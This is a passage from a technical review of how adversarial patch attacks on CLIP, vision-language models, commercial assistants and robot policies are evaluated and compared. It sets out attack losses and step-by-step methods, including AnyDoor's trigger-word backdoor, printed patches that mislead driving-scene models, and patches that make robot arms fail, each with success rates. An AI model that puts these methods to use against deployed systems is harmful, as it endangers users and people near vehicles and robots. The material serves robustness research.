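Pr(k | image) = exp(t · x·y_k) / Σ_j exp(t · x·y_j)

where t is a constant that CLIP learned in training. The attacker adjusts the patch to lower the average of −log Pr(k | image) over many images, and the rest of the classifier method carries over.

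Suppose there are two captions and t is 100, about the value in OpenAI's released models. If the correct caption has a similarity of 0.30 and the target 0.25, the target's probability is 0.7%. If the patch shifts the embedding slightly, raising the target's similarity to 0.32, the target's probability rises to 88% and the label changes.

The captions in the softmax denominator are part of the attack's objective. An adaptation that only raises x·y_k, the image's similarity to the target caption, does not train the patch to lower its similarity to the correct caption, so the target may gain similarity and still rank second. Training against ten captions and testing against two hundred causes a similar problem, because the patch was not optimised against most of the competing captions. Either choice can make a baseline lose to a new method for reasons unrelated to the new method's design.

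Iablochnikov and Rogachev used the full loss. They trained each patch for five passes over photographs from Caltech-256, a set of labelled object images, and tested it on held-out images. On the smallest encoder, ViT-B-16, a 32×32 patch targeting "cake" made it the top-ranked label on 48.5% of images, and a 64×64 patch did so on 81.1%. The picture of a cake succeeded on 17.5%, so optimisation accounts for most of the effect.

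Results look different when patches are transferred to other encoders. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, ranked "cake" first on 20.7% of images with the ViT-B-16 patch and on 15.1% with the picture of a cake. If success means that "cake" appears anywhere in the top five, the rates are 88.7% and 88.2%. A paper that reported only the patch's top-five rate could present it as successful transfer, even though a picture of a cake does about as well.

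Unoptimised patches of plain text reached 83.4% at the largest size tested. CLIP responds strongly to written words, and many of the optimised patches contained fragments of lettering that resembled the target's name. A frame four pixels wide reached 92.3%. On a 224×224 image, such a frame covers 3,520 pixels, an area similar to the 4,096 pixels of a 64×64 square.

These sizes are uncertain because Iablochnikov and Rogachev pasted the patches onto the original photographs before CLIP's preprocessing resized and cropped the patched images. The same 64×64 patch therefore covered a smaller share of a large photograph than of a small one, and cropping could remove part of it. Rerunning the attack with the patch pasted after resizing would be a different baseline.

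The researchers also tried a way to improve transfer that adds little computation. At each training step, they cut a random rectangle out of the patch, enlarged it to full size and added it to the patch, which makes the parts of the patch less dependent on one another. They tested this on classes that had transferred badly. For the target "people", it raised success on an unseen encoder from 1.0% to 23.3% but lowered success on the training encoder from 48.0% to 13.7%. The step therefore suits a baseline for comparing transfer but not one for white-box comparisons, although it made transfer worse for the class "clutter".

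LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, so a patch trained on the encoder alone may also mislead the whole model. Iablochnikov and Rogachev tested this on 25 images with five placements each, but their account is inconsistent. They report that the target appears in around 90% of answers in the results section, but 60% in the conclusion. They also write that the cake picture did as well as the cake patch, while a caption lists the picture's score as zero. The experiment is too unclear to serve as a reference for encoder-only attacks on LLaVA.

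### From a class to a sentence

A text generator has no classes, but it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a target sentence with tokens y_1 to y_n, the usual loss is

L = −Σ_k log Pr(y_k | image, prompt, y_1, …, y_{k−1})

Each term measures how likely the model is to produce the next token of the target if it has already written the tokens before it. If each token in a four-token sentence has probability 0.9, the whole sentence has probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Masked PGD can minimise this loss over the patch pixels without further changes if the attacker has gradients through both the image encoder and the language model.

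AnyDoor uses this loss for an unusual purpose. Lu and colleagues wanted a model to answer normally until the user's question contains a trigger word, SUDO by default, and then to output a fixed sentence. They optimised one perturbation for many images and questions by minimising

w₁ · L(answer with trigger, target sentence) + w₂ · L(answer without trigger, original answer)

The perturbation can take three forms. The "pixel attack" is whole-image noise with a bound, the "corner attack" puts a square patch in each corner, and the "border attack" surrounds the picture with a frame. These are the rates at which LLaVA-1.5 gave exactly the target sentence, after training on 40 images with their questions:

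| Form of AnyDoor | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ε = 32/255 | 52.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Four corners, 32×32 each | 3.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Four corners, 48×48 each | 87.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |

On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, results for AnyDoor's default forms range from 3.0% to 89.5%. If a later table lists "AnyDoor" without its form and size, readers can't tell which version was used. Lu and colleagues say the border is the most effective form and introduces the least noise. If the image measures 336×336 pixels, however, the default border covers 7,920 pixels and the four small corners only 4,096. The larger corners cover 9,216 pixels and come close to the border's results, so area explains much of the difference between the border and the small corners.

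AnyDoor also needs adjusting before it can serve as a baseline for an ordinary targeted patch. The second term of its loss trains the perturbation to have no effect on questions without the trigger, which an ordinary patch doesn't need to do. In a test on the border form, doubling w₁ raised the success rate from 89.5% to 92.5%, and doubling w₂ lowered it to 86.0%. A fairer baseline would drop the trigger and the second term, leaving masked PGD with a sentence loss, averaged over images and prompts. This would be a sensible first baseline for any white-box patch on a text generator.

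The choice of target sentence affects attack success on vision-language models as much as the choice of target class does for LaVAN. With the same border and trigger, success fell to 46.5% when the target was a line of code for deleting an account. InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 tend to answer in a word or two, so Lu and colleagues gave them the short target "error code". A baseline looks weak if its target is a long sentence and the model usually gives short answers, or if it is trained on one prompt and tested on several.

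### Patches made from the model's answers alone

An attacker who sees only the answer can't compute the probability of a target sentence. Liu, Yang and colleagues measured how close the answer was to the target instead. They passed both texts through Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into embeddings, and used one minus the cosine similarity as the loss. They averaged it over images and over three tasks: classification, captioning and answering questions. The attack works as follows:

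1. Try random positions and patterns, and keep the combination whose answers are closest to the target. The position then stays fixed.
2. Add several slight random noises to the patch and query the model with each version.
3. Mark a noise +1 if the average similarity to the target exceeds 0.55, and −1 otherwise.
4. Combine the noises according to their marks to estimate a direction that brings the answers closer to the target.
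5. Move the patch in that direction, with a larger step if the share of +1 marks has risen since the previous round and a smaller one if it has fallen.
6. Repeat within a total of 70,000 queries.

If every noise receives the same mark, the estimate in step 4 is an average of random noises and contains no information. The attack therefore depends on the search in step 1 to find a starting patch that is already near the threshold.

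A 64×64 patch meant to make LLaVA answer "Unknown" raised the similarity between the model's answers and that target from 0.433 to 0.830 on MS-COCO images. Without the adaptive step size, the score reached 0.698. Even unrelated short texts have some similarity, so the patch accounts for only about 0.4 of the 0.830. On another image set, the score was 0.837 for "Unknown" and 0.716 for a less common target, "I hate people".

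The comparison with CroPA's published scores is weak support for the universal patch. CroPA uses gradients to optimise noise over the whole image to work across many prompts. On OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo, the universal patch succeeded in 69% of cases overall and CroPA in 65%. CroPA did better on questions (92% against 84%) and worse on captions (34% against 51%). Liu, Yang and colleagues used the same model, dataset and success measure but did not rerun CroPA, so a different choice of images or prompts could account for the four-point gap.

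It is also unclear how much their patch could change pixels. The formula replaces the original pixels, as in a classic patch. As written, the bound of 16/255 applies to the initial pattern, but the update rule has no step that keeps later patterns within it. Anyone rerunning the attack has to decide whether to enforce the bound throughout, and that choice affects the strength of the baseline.

Liu, Chen and Hu also estimate directions from queries, but they camouflage the patch. It starts as a real picture, such as a photo of a dog, to which the attack adds a perturbation of at most 16/255. The loss has three parts. The spatial part is lower when the patch is statistically similar to the image regions next to it. The spectral part splits the patch, the region it covers and the whole image into coarse and fine patterns of brightness, then compares the patch with the other two. The third part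 pushes the model's answer toward the target, both for the plain patched image and for versions with simulated changes in lighting, movement and camera position.

For LLaVA-1.5 on MS-COCO images, the targeted results were these:

| Attack | Similarity to target | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| MF-Attack | 0.596 | 56.7% |
| AnyDoor | 0.734 | 71.4% |
| CroPA | 0.812 | 74.6% |
| Spatial-spectral patch | 0.890 | 87.5% |

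CroPA and AnyDoor both use gradients but performed worse than an attack with access only to text. Liu, Chen and Hu attribute this to the older attacks' lack of explicit objectives for updating the noise. That explanation doesn't fit AnyDoor, whose loss contains the target sentence. Different constraints are a more likely cause. The bound of 16/255 limits the added perturbation but not the picture of the dog, which can differ from the pixels it covers by any amount.

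Patch size could also explain the new patch's lead over AnyDoor. The new patch has 16,384 pixels, four times as many as AnyDoor's default corners. Liu, Chen and Hu call AnyDoor "patch-based" but don't say which form or size they ran. A 32×32 version of their own patch still reached 80.7%, which partly addresses the concern about size. The lead over AnyDoor also varies with the model, from 16 percentage points in this table to 2 for BLIP-2 on VQAv2.

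They also printed patches and photographed them, collecting 100 images. LLaVA-1.5 gave the exact target for 75.7% of these. The table of physical results leaves out the baselines, so it shows that this patch still works when printed but not whether it works better than AnyDoor would.

### Whole-image attacks in a patch comparison

These tables include attacks that alter every pixel largely because those were the attacks available. The most common, AttackVLM, is a transfer attack that adjusts an image so that a substitute encoder gives it an embedding close to the target's. Its MF-it variant (MF stands for "matching features") targets the embedding of a text, and MF-ii targets the embedding of an image that shows what the text describes.

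If a baseline attack still perturbs the whole image, its result gives a rough idea of how easily the model is misled under a different threat model. Comparing a new patch with that result can't establish that the patch has better pixel values or a better search method, because the patch is allowed to make large changes in a few places while the baseline is allowed only small changes everywhere. Liu, Chen and Hu's comparisons with MF-Attack and CroPA are of this kind.

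In *PhysPatch*, Guo and colleagues confined six whole-image attacks to a patch of 120×120 pixels, with a bound of 16/255 and the same centre as their own patch. This makes the size and pixel range match, but the baselines weren't designed to work as patches. One of them, M-Attack, was introduced in a paper whose title claims over 90% success against GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. When confined to a patch, it succeeded on 29.4% of images with GPT-4o. The two papers also used different images and targets, so the drop can't be attributed to confinement alone.

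PhysPatch optimises position, shape and content together:

1. GPT-4o looks at an outline of the objects in a driving scene and picks a region where someone could plausibly attach a patch.
2. GPT-4o's drawing tool produces an image of the target, such as a stop sign.
3. The attack adjusts the patch so that three CLIP encoders give the scene features similar to those of the target image. It compares the overall embedding and, separately, the ten strongest components of the local features.
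4. Gradients also reshape the mask, which shrinks until it covers about 1% of the scene.

At each step, PhysPatch crops part of the image and enlarges it, a technique from M-Attack that improves transfer. A random crop can miss a small patch, which leaves the patch's pixels with zero gradient, so PhysPatch only uses crops that contain the patch. With ordinary random crops, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 40.3% to 37.5%. FOA-Attack, the strongest baseline, reached 34.3%. If FOA-Attack kept ordinary crops when it was confined to a patch, nearly half of its six-point gap to PhysPatch may come from this choice. Anyone who adapts a cropping attack to patches as a baseline should make the same correction.

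The two original patch attacks did little better than no attack. On GPT-4o, the infrared patch IAP succeeded on 1.5% of images, and DAPatch, which deforms the patch's outline, succeeded on 1.9%. Neither attack matches image features, so their failure shows that detector and classifier losses transfer badly to these models. A more informative baseline would keep the patches' shapes and positions but replace their losses.

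*PhysPatch* also has the widest set of commercial models among these papers. The percentages below are for 992 driving scenes with a stop sign as the target:

| Commercial model | AttackVLM as a patch | FOA-Attack as a patch | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 34.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.2 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking mode | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
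| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4 | 23.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 21.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-max | 0.2 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| QVQ-Plus | 1.0 | 20.5 | 29.2 |

If AttackVLM were the only baseline, PhysPatch would look 20 to 180 times as strong on most of these models. Its lead over FOA-Attack is usually one to six percentage points, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it is 1.1 points, or about 11 images. The GPT-4o results also need some caution, because GPT-4o itself placed the patch, drew the target and judged whether each attack had succeeded.

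All nine models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates measured on them are weak evidence of how the attacks would perform on models released in 2026, which may encode and divide images differently. A new study on current models would have to rerun FOA-Attack and PhysPatch on them. Comparing a new attack's rate on a 2026 model with these older figures would mix the effect of the attack with that of the model.

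### Robot policies

Most studies of patch attacks on robots use OpenVLA as the victim, an open model that controls an arm by predicting seven numbers at each step. Three describe a change of position, three describe a rotation, and one describes whether the gripper opens or closes. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks one, much as a classifier picks a class.

A classifier attack therefore runs on OpenVLA without changes, and Wang and colleagues (2024) used one as a baseline under the name UMA. It lowers the probability of the correct bin. Unlike classes, though, bins have an order. The bin next to the correct one counts as a wrong prediction even though it changes the movement by only about 0.007, so the attack can achieve its objective while the robot carries on almost as before. This adaptation is weak by construction, and the three attacks in the same paper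 all replace its loss:

- UADA, the untargeted action discrepancy attack, pushes each number toward the end of its range that is farther from the correct action.
- UPA, the untargeted position-aware attack, uses only the three position numbers. Its loss falls when the arm moves in a different direction from the intended one and when the two movements are far apart.
- TMA, the targeted manipulation attack, raises the probability of a bin that the attacker has chosen.

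UADA's loss must change smoothly, so it uses the average of the bin values, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, so the farther end is 1. If the model gives probability 0.5 each to the values 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the loss is (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. If the probability on 0.7 moves to 0.9, the average rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. UMA's loss would stay the same, since the correct bin still has probability 0.5.

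Wang and colleagues (2024) applied random rotation and shear to the patch during training and report increases in task failure of up to 100% in simulation and 43% in physical trials. Their attacks have since become the closest to a standard set of baselines for robot policies. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* compares what two of them, UADA and UPA, require of the attacker with what its own attack, EDPA, requires. The standard set is less suitable for comparing transfer because, according to Kot and Jiang, most existing patches overfit to a single model and fail when the attacker can't use the victim model. As with the patch of Brown and colleagues, versions trained on one model are weak baselines for transfer.

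Wang and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker to the first K camera frames of a task. The attacker makes one patch from those frames and leaves it in place for the rest of the task. The attack puts the patch on the 3×3 block of image tokens that receives the most attention from the words of the instruction. It then optimises the pixels to move the model's attention away from the objects that the instruction names, and to steer the arm in whichever of 100 sampled directions would bend its path most sharply.

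For the comparison, they gave UADA, UPA and TMA the same K and the same number of optimisation steps as the new attack. They ran each on the four task suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with 1,000 attempts per suite. With K = 30, the percentages of failed attempts were these:

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 57.4 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 54.7 |
| UPA | 53.8 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 57.2 |
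| TMA | 59.1 | 62.1 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| New attack | 73.8 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 86.6 |

The new attack leads the best baseline in each suite by 13 to 29 points. Both attacks used the same K, so the lead is not due to one having seen more of the task. With only ten frames, the lead disappears on the Spatial suite, where UPA caused 35.2% of attempts to fail and the new attack 33.4%. On the Long suite, the lead grows, with the new attack causing 71.0% of attempts to fail and UPA 37.3%.

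The new attack also uses attention to position its patch, and in a test on the Goal suite that position worked better than a random one. Giving the baselines the same position would show how much of the lead comes from the two new losses. The older attacks may also have had too few steps. Optimising a UADA-style patch over a whole task took 351 to 783 seconds, depending on the suite, compared with 47 to 53 seconds for the new attack. The table with these times has no success rates, so it doesn't show how strong UADA is with the time and frames it was designed for.

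The failure rates also include attempts that would have failed without any patch. Wang and colleagues (2026) did measure this in their physical trials, where the robot failed 28% of attempts at one task and 42% at another without a patch. With an 18×18 cm printed patch in view, it failed 88% and 92% of attempts, respectively. They ran 50 trials per task and condition. They did not test UADA, UPA, TMA or a blank sheet of the same size in the physical trials.

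## Matching patches by size, shape, position and pixel range

AnyDoor's border and its four corner squares differ in area, shape and position, so a gap between their success rates has at least three possible causes. Most patch comparisons have this problem to some degree. Researchers can remove some differences by adjusting the patches' dimensions, but others are part of an attack's design, and matching two patches in one respect can make them differ more in another.

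### Size

Pixel counts are not comparable across models, because classifiers and VLMs take inputs of different sizes. The area fraction corrects for this:

| Patch | Model input | Patch pixels | All pixels | Area fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 224×224 | 2,500 | 50,176 | 4.98% |
| 75×75 | 336×336 | 5,625 | 112,896 | 4.98% |
| 50×50 | 336×336 | 2,500 | 112,896 | 2.21% |
| 42×42 | 299×299 | 1,764 | 89,401 | 1.97% |
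| 42×42 | 224×224 | 1,764 | 50,176 | 3.52% |

The first two patches cover the same share of the image because patch and input both grow by a factor of 1.5. LaVAN's 42×42 patch was designed for Inception v3's 299×299 input. On a classifier with a 224×224 input, the same patch covers a 78% larger share of the image. The equivalent patch there is about 31 pixels wide.

These figures hold only if the attacker adds the patch after preprocessing. Many ImageNet pipelines shrink a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keep the central 224×224 square. A 50×50 patch pasted onto a 500×375 photograph before these steps covers 1.3% of the area. Shrinking makes the patch about 34 pixels wide, and cropping removes much of the surrounding image, so the patch covers 2.3% of the classifier's input. If the patch was in a corner, the crop removes it completely, and the attack fails regardless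 of the patch's pixels.

The same patch can also differ in relative size or shape between models, depending on how they preprocess the image. Guo and colleagues used patches of 120×120 pixels in 1600×900 driving scenes, so each patch covers 1.0% of the scene. A model that squashes the scene into a square keeps that share but turns the patch into a tall rectangle. Cropping to the central square raises the share to 1.8%, and padding the scene to a square lowers it to 0.56%.

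Some VLMs have no fixed input size. LLaVA-1.6, one of the open models in the PhysPatch tests, encodes a shrunken copy of the whole picture together with several tiles at higher resolution. If the model cuts a 672×672 picture into four 336×336 tiles, a 50×50 patch inside one tile covers 0.55% of the picture and of the shrunken copy, 2.2% of its own tile, and none of the other three. A patch that crosses a tile boundary is split between two or four tiles. Qwen2.5-VL keeps an image near its original resolution and uses more tokens for a larger one. Doubling the width and height of both image and patch leaves the area fraction unchanged but roughly quadruples the number of tokens the patch touches. For such models, a paper needs to state the resolution and the number of tiles or tokens as well as the area. With a commercial model that resizes images internally, the researcher may know only the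 size of the submitted image.

Patch size can also differ between optimisation and testing. During optimisation, PhysPatch enlarges random crops that hold 50% to 90% of the scene, so a patch covering 1% of the scene fills between 1.1% and 2.0% of any crop that contains the whole patch. The area fraction of a printed patch changes with its distance from the camera, falling to a quarter when the distance doubles. For a physical test, the useful figure is the range of area fractions over the recorded frames.

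### Shape and tokens

Patches of equal width can differ in area. A circle 50 pixels across has π/4, or 78.5%, of the area of a 50-pixel square. To match the square's area, the circle needs a diameter of 50 × 2/√π, or about 56.4 pixels. Since a mask consists of whole pixels, the safest way to get the area of any shape is to count the pixels set to 1 in its mask.

Two patches of similar area can touch very different numbers of tokens in a vision transformer. A 224×224 input with 16-pixel tokens has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A three-pixel-wide frame around the image covers 224² − 218² = 2,652 pixels, or 5.3% of the image, and touches all 52 edge tokens. A 50×50 square spans four tokens in each direction, or five if it starts on the last pixel of a token. At a random position, it touches 16 tokens about 88% of the time and 20 or 25 otherwise.

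| Shape | Area fraction | Tokens touched | Average share of each touched token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 square | 4.98% | Usually 16 | 61% |
| Frame, 3 pixels wide | 5.29% | 52 | 20% |
| Ten 16×16 squares, aligned with the grid | 5.10% | 10 | 100% |
| Ten 16×16 squares, off the grid in both directions | 5.10% | Up to 40 | 25% |

It isn't obvious which of these patches gives the attacker the most influence. The frame touches more than three times as many tokens as the square, but it controls only a fifth of the pixels in each. The aligned squares control a few tokens completely. Attention lets one token affect all the others, so ten fully controlled tokens may matter more than 52 partially controlled ones. The number of tokens a patch touches also depends on the model's token size. With 32-pixel tokens, the same image has only 49 tokens, and the frame touches 24 of them while the 50×50 square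 touches four to nine.

### Experiments that change the shape

Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Shape Matters* (2022), made the outline part of the optimisation. Their attack is DAPatch, which Guo and colleagues later used as a baseline. It describes the outline by a centre point and 36 rays at equal angles, whose ends form a polygon. For each pixel, the attack divides the pixel's distance from the centre by the distance from the centre to the outline in the same direction. If this ratio is ρ, the mask value is

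m = (tanh(−100(ρ − 1)) + 1) / 2

which is almost exactly 1 at ρ = 0.9 and almost exactly 0 at ρ = 1.1. The function is smooth, so gradients show how a longer or shorter ray would change the classifier's loss. Each step adjusts the pixel values and moves the end of every ray by one pixel. After 70 of 100 steps, the attack rounds the mask to zeros and ones, and the remaining steps change only the pixel values.

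A penalty is meant to keep the patch within a set area, but it has the wrong sign in the printed formula. The formula adds the penalty to the loss, which the update increases, so it would reward a larger patch. Anyone who implements the attack from the paper has to subtract the penalty.

The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images and gave each patch a random position that stayed fixed during the attack. Chen and colleagues call the square and circular baselines "GAP", after the patch of Brown and colleagues. But they optimised each one for a single image at a single position, so these are really masked PGD patches. Chen, Li and colleagues, in the *Appendix* to the paper, list the exact area beside each untargeted success rate. These are five of their seven classifiers at a nominal area of 1%:

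| Classifier | Square (0.964%) | Circle (1.054%) | Deformable patch (area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 95.6% (0.868%) |
| ResNet-152 | 71.0% | 74.4% | 78.8% (0.845%) |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 63.5% | 68.8% | 71.1% (0.956%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 77.2% | 80.9% (0.849%) |
| Swin-B | 68.2% | 77.7% | 79.6% (0.818%) |

At a nominal 1%, the circle beats the square on all seven classifiers, but it is also 9% larger, a difference that disappears when both areas are rounded to 1%. At a nominal 0.5%, where the circle is 1% smaller, each shape wins on some classifiers and no gap exceeds two percentage points. If the square's success kept growing with area at the rate seen between these two sizes, the circle's extra area would give it a lead of about 5.1 points on average. The actual lead averages 4.8 points, so the difference in area is enough to explain it, and the two shapes seem about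 equally effective.

The deformable patch is smaller than the other two in every row, so area can't explain its lead. On ResNet-152 it beat the square by 7.8 points with 12% less area. It also had 36 more values to optimise, so the result shows that fitting an outline to each image helps, not that any one outline is best.

Chen and colleagues also filled the patches with plain white and optimised only the outline. At a nominal area of 2%, the deformed white patch made ResNet-152 misclassify 18.4% of images, while a white circle and a white square each did so on less than 3%. They then filled in the dents of the deformed patch, which raised its area from 1.6% to 4.1%. The larger patch hid everything the first one did, yet its success rate fell to 3.6%. The jagged outline must therefore have misled the classifier in some way other than covering the object.

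Croce and colleagues ran their random search on frames as well as square patches, without matching the areas:

| Attack | Patch | Frame | VGG: patch / frame | ResNet: patch / frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image, untargeted | 20×20 (0.8%) | 2 pixels (3.5%) | 87.8% / 90.2% | 79.5% / 94.0% |
| Per-image, targeted | 40×40 (3.2%) | 3 pixels (5.3%) | 72.7% / 65.7% | 55.6% / 88.0% |
| Universal, targeted | 50×50 (5.0%) | 6 pixels (10.4%) | 70.8% / 55.5% | 30.4% / 65.3% |

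The paper gives the area of the two-pixel frame as 1,176 pixels, but the correct figure is 1,776 (224² − 220²), which the table uses. The frame had the larger area in every row and won every comparison on ResNet, but it lost both targeted comparisons on VGG. Results varied even more between target classes. For universal attacks on VGG, the patch succeeded 80.1% of the time and the frame 2.5% when the target was "colobus", a monkey. When the target was "butcher shop", the patch succeeded 44.1% of the time and the frame 83.5%. A test on only one model and one target class could therefore support either conclusion about which shape is better.

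Changing a baseline's shape can also make its search method less effective. Square Attack, an older random search, changes one square of pixels at a time. Its squares have to be tiny to fit inside a three-pixel frame, and it reached the target on 32.9% of images with VGG. Croce and colleagues modified the search to accept squares that only partly overlap the frame, and their version reached 65.7%. A researcher who only swaps the mask of an existing attack may be measuring how poorly its search fits the new shape.

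The most extreme way to split a patch is to scatter its pixels, as in the 50-pixel attack by Croce and colleagues. That attack fooled VGG on 97.6% of correctly classified images, while their 20×20 patch, with eight times as many pixels and the same limit of 10,000 queries, fooled it on 87.8%. Keeping all the pixels together is therefore a severe restriction, at least on this classifier, and an attack that spreads its pixels over several pieces has an advantage over a single patch even when their areas are equal.

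There is little evidence for VLMs. Guo and colleagues replaced PhysPatch's adaptive mask with a fixed 120×120 square and attacked four models again. The adaptive mask starts from values that peak at the centre of the chosen region and fall off smoothly, and it includes the pixels whose values are above a threshold. The attack increases the values at pixels where the gradient is positive and raises the threshold at every step, so the mask shrinks toward the pixels whose values have increased most.

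| Model | Fixed square | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.4% |

The gains range from 12 to 29 images out of 992. They are all in the same direction, but the mask can also move within its region as it shrinks, so the test doesn't separate the effect of shape from that of position. All the patches had a pixel bound of 16/255, and the outline may have a larger or smaller effect when the pixels inside it can take any value.

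The AnyDoor results allow a rough comparison on LLaVA-1.5. If the input is 336×336 pixels and each token covers 14×14 pixels, the four 48×48 corner patches cover 8.2% of the image and touch 64 tokens, while the six-pixel border covers 7.0% and touches 92. Their success rates differed by at most two percentage points on the three datasets. This is equally consistent with the border's extra tokens making up for its smaller area and with both patches being so large that neither property mattered. An experiment that settles the question would need to change the number of tokens while holding area and position constant, which neither this comparison nor the PhysPatch test does.

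### Position

A fixed position, such as the bottom right corner, is easy to reproduce and usually leaves the main object visible. It suits a comparison of pixel values if every attack optimises its patch for that same position. A patch trained on random positions is at a disadvantage there, because training it to work elsewhere too makes it weaker at that position.

When patches are placed at random, the researcher draws one or more positions per image and gives every attack the same ones, so that none benefits from lucky draws. Croce and colleagues tested each universal patch on 500 images at 100 random positions per image, which averages out most of the luck. Random placement still covers the centre of an image more often than the edges. A 50×50 patch that has to fit inside a 224×224 image can start at 175 places in each direction. A pixel near the centre lies under the patch in (50/175)²,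 or 8.2%, of placements, and a corner pixel in only one of 30,625. Since photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, random patches cover it more often than the patch's share of the image area suggests.

A patch can cause errors just by covering the object, even if it hasn't been optimised. In the white-patch tests, plain circles and squares of about 5% made ViT-B/16 fail on 2.0% to 2.7% of images, and MobileNet v2 on 5.9% to 10.2%. Those patches were placed at random, and a patch placed over the object would presumably cause more errors. The usual way to measure the effect of covering the object is to put a blank patch in the same place as the adversarial one. With VLMs, the important object also depends on the prompt, since a patch over a dog matters more when the question is about the dog.

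A baseline patch placed at random is at a disadvantage against an attack that optimises its position. One remedy is to optimise the baseline's position too. Croce and colleagues ran a location-optimised baseline that updates the pixels, tries shifting the patch by five pixels in each of four directions, and keeps a shift that raises the loss. Another remedy is to give every attack the position that the new method found, as Guo and colleagues did with PhysPatch. This isolates the effect of the pixels and shape but hides any weakness in the position search. It can also favour the new method if that method chose the position to suit its own patch, although PhysPatch picks the initial region before it optimises any pixels.

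Searching for a position uses up queries. Patch-RS reached 87.8% on VGG when it used one query in five on position, but only 76.8% when it used nine in ten. Adding a position search without tuning this ratio can therefore weaken a baseline.

### Pixel range

Under a bound of 16/255, each colour value in a patch can take at most 33 of the 256 levels. An attack such as that of Brown and colleagues works by painting strong patterns over the image, and 33 levels centred on the original value leave almost no room for that. For a small change, the effect on the loss is approximately

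Σ_i g_i · Δ_i

where g_i is the gradient at pixel i and Δ_i is the change to that pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bounded attack can move each pixel by at most 0.063. A free attack can push it all the way to black or white, which is a distance of 0.5 on average if the useful direction is unrelated to the pixel's original value. By this estimate a free patch has about eight times the effect of a bounded patch of the same area, and a bounded patch would need about 40% of the image to match a free one covering 5%. Neural networks aren't linear over such distances, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why an older attack can lose badly after a researcher adds a bound "for fairness".

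Whole-image attacks have the opposite problem. The PhysPatch comparison confines them to a patch, which removes 99% of the pixels they can change, but keeps the bound at 16/255, so they can't change the remaining pixels by more than before.

In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) attacked Inception v3 on 50 images, confining the noise to central regions of different sizes. PGD with a stated bound of 0.02 succeeded on every image when it could change the whole image or three quarters of it, on 84% with half, and on 36% with a quarter. The C&W attack, which penalises the total change but sets no limit per pixel, fell only from 82% to 72%. This fits the idea that an attack can make up for a smaller region if it is allowed to change each pixel more. However, Reddy and Gujral report that the spread between PGD's highest and lowest noise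 values nearly quadrupled. With steps of 0.01 and a bound of 0.02, that spread can at most double, so they may not have enforced the bound as described.

The units of a bound also need checking. TensorFlow's standard preprocessing for Inception scales pixels to between −1 and 1. A bound of 0.02 on that scale allows a change of 2.6 levels out of 255, while the same bound on a scale from 0 to 1 allows 5.1.

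Guo and colleagues also don't say whether the bound in the PhysPatch comparison applied to the two original patch attacks, DAPatch and the infrared patch, as it did to the adapted whole-image attacks. On FID, where a lower score means that the attacked images look more like the originals, the infrared patch scored 26.3 and every other attack scored between 3.6 and 8.6. The infrared patch therefore probably changed its pixels more freely. DAPatch scored 7.5, close to the bounded attacks, so the bound may have applied to it. If so, its 1.9% success on GPT-4o reflects both an unsuitable loss and a pixel range it wasn't designed for.

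A bound relative to the original image makes little sense for a printed patch. The print covers whatever is behind it, so staying within 16/255 of the original pixels would mean printing a near copy of the hidden surface, which would match from only one viewpoint and in one light. A bound relative to a chosen picture, as in the camouflaged patches of Brown and colleagues, is easier to apply to a print.

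If a new attack needs a bound on pixel values and the baseline doesn't, the researcher can run both attacks with and without the bound. The bounded results show which attack works better when the patch must be hard to notice, and the unbounded results show which works better otherwise. If the ranking changes, the new attack's advantage depends on the bound.

### Choosing what to match

Comparisons usually match patches by area, which shows only which attack achieves more with the same number of pixels. This works well for two compact patches with the same pixel range and position rule. It is less useful for comparing a square with a frame, because their pixels reach different parts of the image. Areas should be matched by exact pixel count, particularly for small patches, where success rises steeply with area.

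Matching the number of tokens touched helps when a researcher suspects that one attack does better because it is spread over more tokens. If a ring of small pieces beats a square of equal area, and also beats a square broken into pieces that touch as many tokens as the ring, the spread alone can't explain the lead. Matching isn't always possible. A frame touches all 52 edge tokens even when it is one pixel wide, so no frame can match the 16 tokens of the square. PhysPatch uses three CLIP encoders with tokens of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, and no single patch design matches the count on all three. The token size of a commercial model may be unknown, and a convolutional network has no tokens to count.

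Plotting success against area shows how large a patch each attack needs, and whether their order holds at other sizes. The results of Chen and colleagues on ResNet-152 show what a single size can hide:

| Nominal area | Untargeted: square / deformable | Targeted: square / deformable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44.3% / 52.2% | Not tested |
| 1% | 71.0% / 78.8% | 5.3% / 9.1% |
| 2% | 89.5% / 93.1% | Not tested |
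| 3% | 96.5% / 97.9% | 41.1% / 48.7% |
| 5% | 99.5% / 99.8% | 68.8% / 78.1% |
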